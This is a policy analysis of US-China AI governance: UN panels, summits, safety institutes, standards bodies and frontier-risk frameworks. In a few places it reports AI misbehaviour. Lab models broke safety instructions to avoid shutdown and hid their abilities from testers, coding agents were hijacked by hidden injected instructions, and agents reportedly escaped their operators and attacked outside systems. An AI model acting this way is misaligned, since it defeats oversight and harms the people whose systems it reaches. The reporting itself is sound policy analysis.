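American and Chinese officials attend the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a series of international AI summits. Scientists from both countries sit on a UN panel that assesses AI, although the US government voted against appointing it. Two other projects include only one of the two governments. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and China does not belong to the network of national AI safety institutes. None of these bodies can require a government or company to do anything. The two countries also meet in the Security Council, the G20 and APEC, where AI is one subject among many.

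### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created both UN bodies with a single resolution on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it. States adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States did not force a vote on it, although it forced one that same morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

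The United States changed its approach within six months. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 experts for the UN's scientific panel on AI, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

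The United States opposed the appointments to the UN's scientific panel on AI, but it could not block them in the General Assembly, as it could have with a veto in the UN's cyber talks. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing his links to a state-owned bank.

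The panel's members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who founded LawZero, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, and they can produce misleading results, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Later that month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

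On cyber security, the panel cites a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce known flaws in real software. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. Agents are also vulnerable to attack. Attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents or code that the agents read.

The panel's conclusions about biological weapons are more cautious. It cites studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered pathogens, but says the size of the danger remains poorly understood. It did not consider autonomous weapons, because the General Assembly limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI.

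The members say they broadly agree with the findings but that nobody has to endorse every point. The report is therefore good evidence that experts from rival countries, including China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, can agree on a description of the risks, but weaker evidence that their governments can. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work.

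### What happened in Geneva

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries. Companies, universities and civil society groups also took part.

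The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Tanner and colleagues report that she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Her presence is consistent with the position a State Department official described in June, that the United States opposes global AI standards but sees value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026).

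China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, repeated his government's call for a central UN role and more capacity building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The remark was probably aimed at the United States, although Xinhua does not quote him naming any country.

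Both delegations wanted AI to spread, but each favoured its own approach. Neither speech, as reported, addressed safety, the first of Guterres's priorities. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an unofficial transcript, he had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can reach and submit it to independent oversight.

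The session did not produce a negotiated text. The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary in which they identified four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI promises benefits for development, but governments must weigh them against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit.
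- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost any government could accept these points. They do not cover testing frontier models or reporting accidents, where agreement would be more useful but harder to reach.

The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, which led to the Dialogue. The panel expects to publish its first full report that year. The General Assembly has not authorised any sessions after this one, so the review may determine whether the Dialogue continues. The panel's mandate runs until 2029 regardless of what happens in New York.

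### The AI summits

Britain started the AI summits outside the UN to address the dangers of frontier AI. Each host has since set the agenda, and the focus has moved from safety towards development.

| Summit | Main text | United States | China | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
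| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed | Access, jobs and energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Development and wider access |

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The declaration contained no obligations, but both the United States and China endorsed its description of the danger. Britain had invited China despite objections from some of its own politicians.

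The Seoul summit went further on safety. Ministers agreed to work on identifying thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, for example if it could help a user build a chemical weapon. Separately, 16 companies promised to publish their own thresholds and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. One of them was China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, although the Chinese government did not sign the summit's main text.

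The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed and the United States refused. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement did not address national security enough. About 60 governments and international organisations backed the text, which was mainly about making AI accessible and sustainable. Vice President JD Vance used his speech there to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", as Michael Kratsios put it a year later in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

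India, the first host from the Global South, built its summit around "people, planet, and progress", according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). On 20 February, Kratsios restated the American rejection of global governance, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States and China were both among the 86 countries that supported the summit's declaration, which came out the next day. It called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and listed several voluntary projects, mostly for sharing tools and widening access.

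The United States could sign the declaration easily because it did not commit the country to anything and its emphasis on spreading AI suited American exporters. The officials in charge of Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program both travelled with Kratsios, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). China could also sign easily because access for developing countries is its own main theme.

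Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one, but it contained much less about catastrophic risk. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Swiss could return the focus to safety, but a host that wants both the United States and China to sign has good reason to copy India's approach.

### The Safety Report and the safety institutes

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular review of the science, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. Like the UN panel, the report makes no specific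 policy recommendations.

China nominated an adviser for both full editions of the report. The United States nominated one for the first but declined to back the second, although it had commented on drafts. The lack of American backing hurt the report's standing more than its content, since the writers could still use American research, and most of the leading companies are American.

The report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law and guide Chinese work on tracking incidents, according to participants in a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. The participants were anonymous and the summary does not name the laws, so this is hard to check. If they are right, officials in Beijing use a classification that Western officials also know, even though the US government no longer backs the report.

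The same participants thought that views of AI risk were converging across forums, partly because the Safety Report and the UN panel's report cover many of the same issues. This overlap overstates the agreement because the two reports are not independent. Bengio leads both groups, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the dilemma that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may act too late.

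The network of AI safety institutes, which brings together public testing bodies such as AISI and CAISI, does more practical work. Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests in which several institutes examine the same model, often in different languages, and compare their methods. If two institutes get different results, they can find out whether the model or the test caused the difference.

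The network survived the change of administration in Washington, but it and its British and American members dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States is still a member, probably because comparing measurements does not look like global governance. The network may also grow. Germany told the Geneva meeting that it would set up a national institute connected to international networks, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

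China is not a member of the network. In February 2025, several of its universities, laboratories and state research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. Informal contact is possible. Axios (2025) mentions participants from safety institutes in Canada, China and Singapore in its report on the UN meetings of September 2025. China is also trying to build its own group of partners. Tanner and colleagues note that a Chinese state research academy, in Geneva in July 2026, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and ability to test models.

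Full membership for China looks unlikely while the United States treats Chinese AI as a security threat. China may find it easier to start with Singapore, which belongs to the network and has good relations with both powers. For example, Chinese and Singaporean testers could run the network's published tests on the same open-weight model and compare results, which would not require the United States to share anything confidential.

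### What can forums without enforcement do?

The most useful product of these forums is probably a common account of the evidence. If American and Chinese officials have to discuss an AI agent that escaped its operators, it helps if both have read the same explanation of how models hide what they can do. The UN panel's report provides one that neither government wrote. The panel's co-chairs call it a common baseline, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

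However, a scientific review soon goes out of date. The UN panel's 40 members took three months to write theirs. They say the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, but by November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The panel also has no power to obtain companies' internal data. It acknowledges that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and choose most of what governments see. A shared account based on published research will therefore miss the newest dangers, which usually appear first inside laboratories.

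Regular meetings also keep people in touch when relations between their governments are bad. The four American and Chinese members of the UN panel will work together until 2029 whether or not the two governments are talking. At an event in Geneva that Tsinghua University held with the Simon Institute, a Swiss organisation, the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan defended international scientific cooperation, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Such contacts are easy to maintain, but nobody has shown that they have changed either government's policy.

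Small states gain more from these forums than the two leaders do. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. In Geneva, these countries could at least speak. The minister from the Maldives, a country of about half a million people, said the future of AI would be judged by "whether it works for countries like ours". Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". If developing countries insist on building capacity first, rules for frontier AI will have to wait. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) still consider the Dialogue a rare opportunity because other avenues for cooperation are shrinking rapidly.

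Critics often complain that such forums multiply without accomplishing much, and the UN's own figures support them. A UNESCO official told the Geneva meeting that 66 UN bodies were running 623 AI initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one body. In the same week, Geneva hosted the AI for Good summit, a long-running forum on the information society, and the first meeting of a new commission of heads of state and technology executives. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow all of this, so the states that most need a voice may find it hardest to take part.

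The panel describes the summits, the institutes' network and similar venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggests a continuous UN platform as one remedy, though a UN body might be expected to favour a UN solution. Such a platform would give every state a permanent seat, but the United States already thinks the UN has overreached.

Critics also point out that the United States and China deal with each other directly on matters important to them, as in their AI dialogue. In July, participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the two governments first cooperated on a specific problem. One participant thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks.

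The critics are right about where decisions on frontier AI will come from in the next few years, but a channel between two governments does little for other countries. For example, a warning line between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted the Australian government to the OpenAI agent in its health statistics database. The Global Dialogue has no procedure for such a warning either. It could start work on one in New York in May 2027, but the co-chairs' four points of agreement do not mention it.

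## Who writes the technical standards, and does US withdrawal cost influence there?

Engineers, many of them company employees, write the technical standards for AI in committees where American and Chinese experts still work together. The United States stayed in the main standards bodies when it ordered its withdrawal from 66 other organisations in January 2026. So far it has lost influence over training and over human rights language by withdrawing, but there is little sign that it has lost influence over the specifications.

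### From proposal to published standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are independent bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025 it had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

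Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A company that follows it decides who is responsible for each AI system, assesses the risks and regularly checks whether its controls work. An auditor can then certify the company. The certificate covers the company's procedures and does not show that any particular model is safe.

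A standard normally goes through five stages. The rules below come from the current Directives, a single rulebook for both ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2026). The Directives took effect on 5 October 2026, according to *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026).

1. Proposal. A national body or a partner organisation such as the OECD proposes the project, and the committee usually has 12 weeks to vote. Only participating members, the countries that commit to taking an active part, have a vote at this stage. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of them must also nominate experts.

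2. Working draft. The experts write a text in a working group until they agree on it.

3. Committee draft. Member countries have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means that no important group still opposes the draft on a substantial issue. Consensus does not require unanimity, and an objector has no veto.

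4. Ballot. Every national body in ISO and IEC can vote on the draft over 12 weeks, including those outside the committee. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the revised text usually goes to another vote, which lasts six weeks.

5. Publication. ISO and IEC correct any remaining errors and publish the standard within six weeks.

ISO/IEC 42001 took about four years under earlier versions of these rules. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up an advisory group in October 2019, approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. The standard came out in December 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says the ISO/IEC process has great legitimacy but argues that it is probably too slow for frontier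 AI.

### How many countries can block a standard?

A draft passes the ballot stage if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Each country has one vote, however many experts it sends.

Suppose that 36 participating members vote and no other country does. The two-thirds test requires 24 votes in favour, but the other test allows at most nine against. The draft therefore needs 27 votes in favour to pass, and ten countries can block it.

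The two-thirds test becomes the harder one to meet when enough other countries also vote in favour. If 12 observers or outsiders did so, there would be 48 votes in all, and the draft could pass with 12 negative votes. It would then need support from only 24 of the 36 participating members.

A bloc can therefore block a standard much more easily than it can get one approved. SC 42 had 49 participating members in September 2025. If all of them voted and nobody else did, 13 could block a draft, but 37 would have to support it. WAICO has just enough members to reach 37, but probably not all of them take part in SC 42, so it would likely need votes from other countries. The United States and its allies would also struggle to reach 37 without outside votes.

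Blocking also takes some effort, because countries that vote no must give technical reasons. ISO and IEC do not officially allow countries to align their votes, but Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, reports that it happens anyway, and that China sometimes persuades others to vote with it while European countries often split.

Open conflict seems to be rare in SC 42. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) lists 34 resolutions from the committee's October 2024 meeting, all passed unanimously unless otherwise noted. These were decisions about the committee's work rather than ballots on finished drafts, but they suggest that members settle most disagreements before a vote. The experts who write the early drafts probably have more influence than the voting rules imply.

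### Companies in ISO and IEC, governments in the ITU

A company cannot join SC 42 directly. Its engineers take part through a national body, which for the United States is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit. A multinational can do this in several countries at once. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) gives the example of an American company with offices in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney, which could pay for experts in several national delegations. Statistics by country don't capture this influence, which probably favours the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

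China's national body, the Standardization Administration of China, is a government agency. Companies still do much of the work, and Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led". By December 2025 more than 100 Chinese experts had registered in SC 42, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026). That is about an eighth of the committee's 800 or so experts.

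Americans hold the most senior posts. Wael Diab, an American, will chair SC 42 until the end of 2027, and ANSI runs its secretariat, according to ISO. The chair cannot overrule the members, but he judges when they have reached consensus. As of September 2025, Irish experts led two of the five main working groups, including the one on trustworthiness, and American, Japanese and Chinese experts each led one of the others. The Chinese-led group deals with computing methods, such as how to measure a model's performance.

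AI safety specialists are harder to find in these groups. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* notes that most SC 42 members lack deep technical expertise in AI, and that a government institute can take part only by advising its national body or persuading that body to nominate one of the institute's experts. This is a weakness because SC 42 has started projects on reporting AI incidents and testing AI systems, both of which would benefit from people who have examined frontier models.

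The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has 194 member governments, and companies can join its technical work with fewer rights. Chinese ministries and companies often submit proposals together. In May 2025, for example, China's industry ministry, China Telecom and the equipment maker ZTE filed a paper on how the ITU should carry out a resolution on AI, *Coordinated implementation of WTSA Resolution 101 on AI technologies* (ITU, 2025).

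ITU standards matter most in developing countries, which adopt them as policy more often than rich countries do, according to the 2019 South China Morning Post article *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. At the time, ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. A government that adopts such a standard may end up buying equipment from the companies that wrote it, since their products already comply.

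### How a voluntary standard gains force

No law obliges companies to follow ISO/IEC 42001, but customers can require it. For example, a city that wants AI to manage its traffic lights might accept bids only from companies certified to the standard.

Trade law also pressures governments to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. If Malaysia created its own test for medical scanners that use AI when an ISO/IEC test already existed, countries that export scanners could challenge the rule, and Malaysia would have to justify it. However, the agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to a chatbot sold as an online service.

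European law gives some standards a stronger effect. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the AI Act. Once the Commission cites one of these in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. A company may comply another way, but it then has to show that its method meets those requirements.

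CEN and CENELEC can write their own text or adopt an international one. In 2024 they adopted ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risks. Adoption alone did not create a legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but the European committee uses the guide as a foundation for its work. According to SESEC (2026), a Chinese national standard for assessing companies' ability to manage AI risks also draws on the guide. A company that has prepared for the European rules may therefore already have done much of the work needed to meet the Chinese standard.

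China has also adopted SC 42's standards on AI terminology and management systems, according to SESEC (2025). Chinese, European and American companies can therefore describe AI risks in similar terms and manage them in similar ways while their governments argue about global governance.

### Measures of national influence

Researchers often count secretariats, which organise a committee's work and help to set its agenda. The United States still held slightly more ISO secretariats than China in March 2025, but its lead was much smaller than in the November 2021 figures from SESEC's *Participation in ISO*.

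| Measure | Date | United States | China | Highest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO secretariats | November 2021 | 98 | 68 | Germany, 132 | SESEC |
| ISO secretariats | March 2025 | 92 | 90 | Germany, 134 | Clingendael |
| ISO committees joined | March 2025 | 562 | 778 | China, 778 | Clingendael |
| IEC secretariats | 2024 | 27 | 15 | Germany, 38 | United States Studies Centre |

China's rise looks steeper when the count includes convenors, who lead the groups that draft standards. The United States Studies Centre found that China held 21 secretariats and convenorships in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, the third-highest total. But OECD members still held 84% of these posts, and China had fewer than one would expect from its output of patents and scientific papers.

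Leadership counts also give a secretariat for steel pipes the same weight as the one for AI. In 2021 China belonged to all 100 ISO committees that dealt with digital technology but ran only seven, while the United States ran 24. China has since gained ground, and a Chinese expert now chairs the ISO/IEC committee on brain-computer interfaces.

Published standards are better evidence of influence. By September 2025, a Chinese working group on AI had led work on six international standards, and SC 42 had published 40 documents in total. If all six came from SC 42, China led about 15% of its output, which is substantial but far from control.

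China's rise looks more dramatic in counts of proposals. Chinese companies made 4% of the annual contributions to the ITU's telecommunications standards in 2002 and 55% in 2021, according to research cited by the United States Studies Centre. GMT8 Press' *During the "Fourteenth Five-Year Plan" period, China took the lead in formulating* (2025) cites official Chinese figures of 880 new proposals for international standards in certain industries between 2021 and 2025.

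These numbers overstate influence because other members may reject a proposal or rewrite it until little of the original remains. Chinese authorities also pay companies for work on standards, sometimes according to how many proposals they submit, which encourages companies to submit weak ones. ITU participants have complained of committees receiving dozens of "low-quality proposals" that slow everyone's work. The most important standards for mobile phones come from another body, the industry-led 3GPP, so a large share of ITU proposals gives less control over mobile networks than it seems to.

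The US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), commissioned Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022). According to the United States Studies Centre, the study found that China's effective influence in ISO and IEC had grown very little despite its greater activity, and American companies told the researchers that both bodies had robust rules. *A New "Great Game?"* found more Chinese influence in the ITU than in those two bodies. The study is four years old and relies on the views of American companies, but they had good reason to complain if Chinese rivals were taking over.

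### What the United States has done since 2025

The United States did not leave ISO, IEC or the ITU in its January 2026 withdrawals. Jovan Kurbalija, a digital diplomacy specialist, thinks this was a practical calculation. According to Digital Watch's summary of his argument, the United States can often project power more efficiently through such bodies than through bilateral deals, for example on how technologies work together across borders.

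American and Chinese delegates attended a meeting of SC 42's parent committee in Chengdu in November 2025, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. The United States, Japan and Britain questioned the scope of the Chinese-chaired committee on brain-computer interfaces, and a small group is now working to clarify it. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance, as SESEC (2025) summarises it, seeks global agreement on standards through existing bodies (the ITU, ISO and IEC).

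The United States has been more combative in the ITU. At a development conference in Baku in November 2025, its delegation left several negotiating groups and called for the agency to go "back to basics" and deal only with telecommunications and digital development, according to Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School. The delegation rejected references to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and opposed broad language on climate change, diversity and gender unless it related directly to the ITU's technical work.

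Even so, an American kept the agency's top job. On 12 November 2026, governments at the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as secretary-general, according to Neenan (2026), in *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU*. The United States sponsored her candidacy. She ran unopposed and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. In 2022 she beat a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25, ITU results show.

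The result shows that the withdrawals did not provoke a backlash against American candidates, but the secretary-general manages the agency rather than writing its standards. Chinese influence is spread more widely through the ITU's working levels. In a brochure for the conference, the Chinese government (2026) counted 25 Chinese experts among the chairs and vice-chairs of ITU groups.

When the conference ended on 27 November, AI standards for security and interoperability were among the ITU's priorities for the next four years, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the final documents. Some governments had wanted to give the ITU a larger role in running the internet. The ITU did not say in its closing announcement what became of their proposals, so it is hard to judge how far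 the United States succeeded in narrowing the agency's work.

Within the US, NIST has a smaller part in frontier AI policy than its expertise would suggest. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to the most powerful models. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role. However, NIST's testing centre, CAISI, has its own agreements to evaluate five American developers' models before release. Those evaluations could supply the evidence for a good international testing standard if NIST can publish its methods, but much of the work may stay secret if it moves to intelligence agencies.

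### Standards set by use

Some of the most important specifications for AI never went through an international ballot. One is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. It gives AI systems a common way to connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Without a shared protocol, programmers would have to build 200 separate connections to link ten AI applications to 20 tools, but with one they need only 30, one for each application and each tool.

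In March 2025, OpenAI adopted a protocol that its rival Anthropic had released four months earlier. Chinese companies such as Alibaba supported it soon afterwards. That April, Google published a separate protocol for communication between AI agents. Anthropic and Google later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, so neither company formally controls its protocol any longer. But American engineers designed the early versions, and everyone who builds on them inherits those engineers' choices.

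Formal standards committees are still catching up on AI agents. In 2025, SC 42's data group planned to work on managing data for agents within a year, and another group listed agents among possible projects for the next three years. Chinese officials have also put agent protocols on their national work plan, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025*. A separate Chinese protocol could divide the market, but Chinese developers who want foreign customers would have good reason to keep supporting existing protocols.

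ISO and IEC also have a shortcut for specifications that are already in use. A committee can adopt another organisation's document as a "publicly available specification" if a simple majority of the participating members that vote approve it in an eight-week ballot. A protocol that American companies designed could therefore gain international status without the years of drafting that ISO/IEC 42001 needed.

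The market spreads safety rules less reliably than it spreads shared protocols. A company has a strong commercial reason to adopt a shared protocol because it gains customers when its agent can connect to more tools. It has much less reason to adopt a common rule for reporting accidents if its rivals do not, since the reports might drive customers away. Companies usually adopt such rules only when a law or a large buyer requires them.

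### Does withdrawal cost influence?

The withdrawals of January 2026 cannot have caused the earlier decline in US leadership at ISO. The United States Studies Centre dates the decline in US leadership posts to about 2015, and the number of US secretariats had fallen from 98 to 92 by March 2025. The withdrawals might still do damage that later counts will show, but it is hard to see how they would do so directly. The United States remains a member of the standards bodies, and American companies pay for their own experts and have commercial reasons to keep sending them.

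The US government's treatment of its own companies may pose a greater risk to American influence over specifications. After it put the Chinese equipment maker Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, some American companies avoided standards meetings that Huawei attended because they feared technical discussions might count as illegal exports. The Commerce Department had to issue a rule in 2020 to bring them back. The United States Studies Centre recommends that governments give experts clear instructions on what they may discuss, which seems more useful than sending more delegates who are afraid to speak.

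The harm from withdrawal is easier to see in the values that standards express. The Freedom Online Coalition, which the United States has now left, argued at an ITU assembly in October 2024 that technical standards should respect human rights. Alais writes that European governments are now trying to build that principle into the ITU's procedures, and that they had sought help from the Biden administration, largely without success. The United States has therefore left a campaign that it had never done much to support in the ITU.

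Training could eventually affect the specifications too. By September 2019 China had signed 90 agreements on technical standards with 52 countries and regions, according to Clingendael, which argues that countries using Chinese standards are more likely to support those standards in international bodies. WAICO may strengthen this effect, since one of its functions is to harmonise standards. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. If they do, and the United States offers them little training of its own, China could gradually win enough votes in SC 42 to block drafts it dislikes. It would still need support from well outside WAICO to pass its own drafts.

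## On which AI risks do the blocs already agree, and what can they safely share?

American, European and Chinese texts on severe AI risk name many of the same dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. The texts differ more on what developers must do about these dangers, and only some are binding. Rivals can share definitions of incidents and general safety procedures fairly safely. Detailed tests of dangerous abilities are riskier to share, because a good test can help a rival build a stronger model.

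### The main texts on severe risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed procedure. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a company that signs the code promises to assess four risks in each of its most powerful models: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company must then set measurable thresholds for how much of each risk is acceptable and use them to decide whether to develop or release a model, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to meet mandatory duties under the AI Act.

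China's closest official equivalent is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national standards committee for cyber security, writes the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Version 2.0 came out in September 2025, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that it reflected growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. That version also covered knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

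The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, and break out of a test environment to attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The framework advises grading risks by where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The framework is not law, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a "toolbox" that prepared the ground for more detailed rules.

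A second Chinese framework is aimed at frontier developers. Its authors are Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. One red line in the 2025 version was lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A developer whose model crosses a yellow line should add safeguards, such as checking who its customers are and filtering their requests. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should stop its release and may have to restrict further development.

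In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, including the theft of model weights. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report incidents, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The federal government has only the voluntary early-access system from Trump's order of June 2026.

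| Text | Severe risks covered | What triggers action | What developers do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | More than 10²⁵ training operations, then the company's own risk thresholds | Assess risks, decide on release accordingly, report serious incidents | Code voluntary, AI Act duties binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 (China) | Cyberattacks, weapons knowledge, deceptive models and loss of control, among many others | A grade based on setting, intelligence and scale of use | Apply safeguards that suit the grade | No |
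| Shanghai–Concordia framework | Cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control | Test results that cross yellow or red lines | Add safeguards, or suspend release | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (US states) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI, loss of control | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for large companies | Publish a framework, report critical incidents | Yes |
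| US executive order of June 2026 | Mainly cyber security | A developer volunteers a frontier model | Give the government up to 30 days' access before release | No |

The frameworks' lists of risks are much more alike than the conditions that trigger their provisions. Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and it turned out to be very good at hacking. The EU's duties would apply, but SB 53 would not, because the company used too little computing power. Under the Shanghai–Concordia framework, the answer would depend on the model's test results, and under TC260's, partly on how widely people used the model.

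### Binding rules in China

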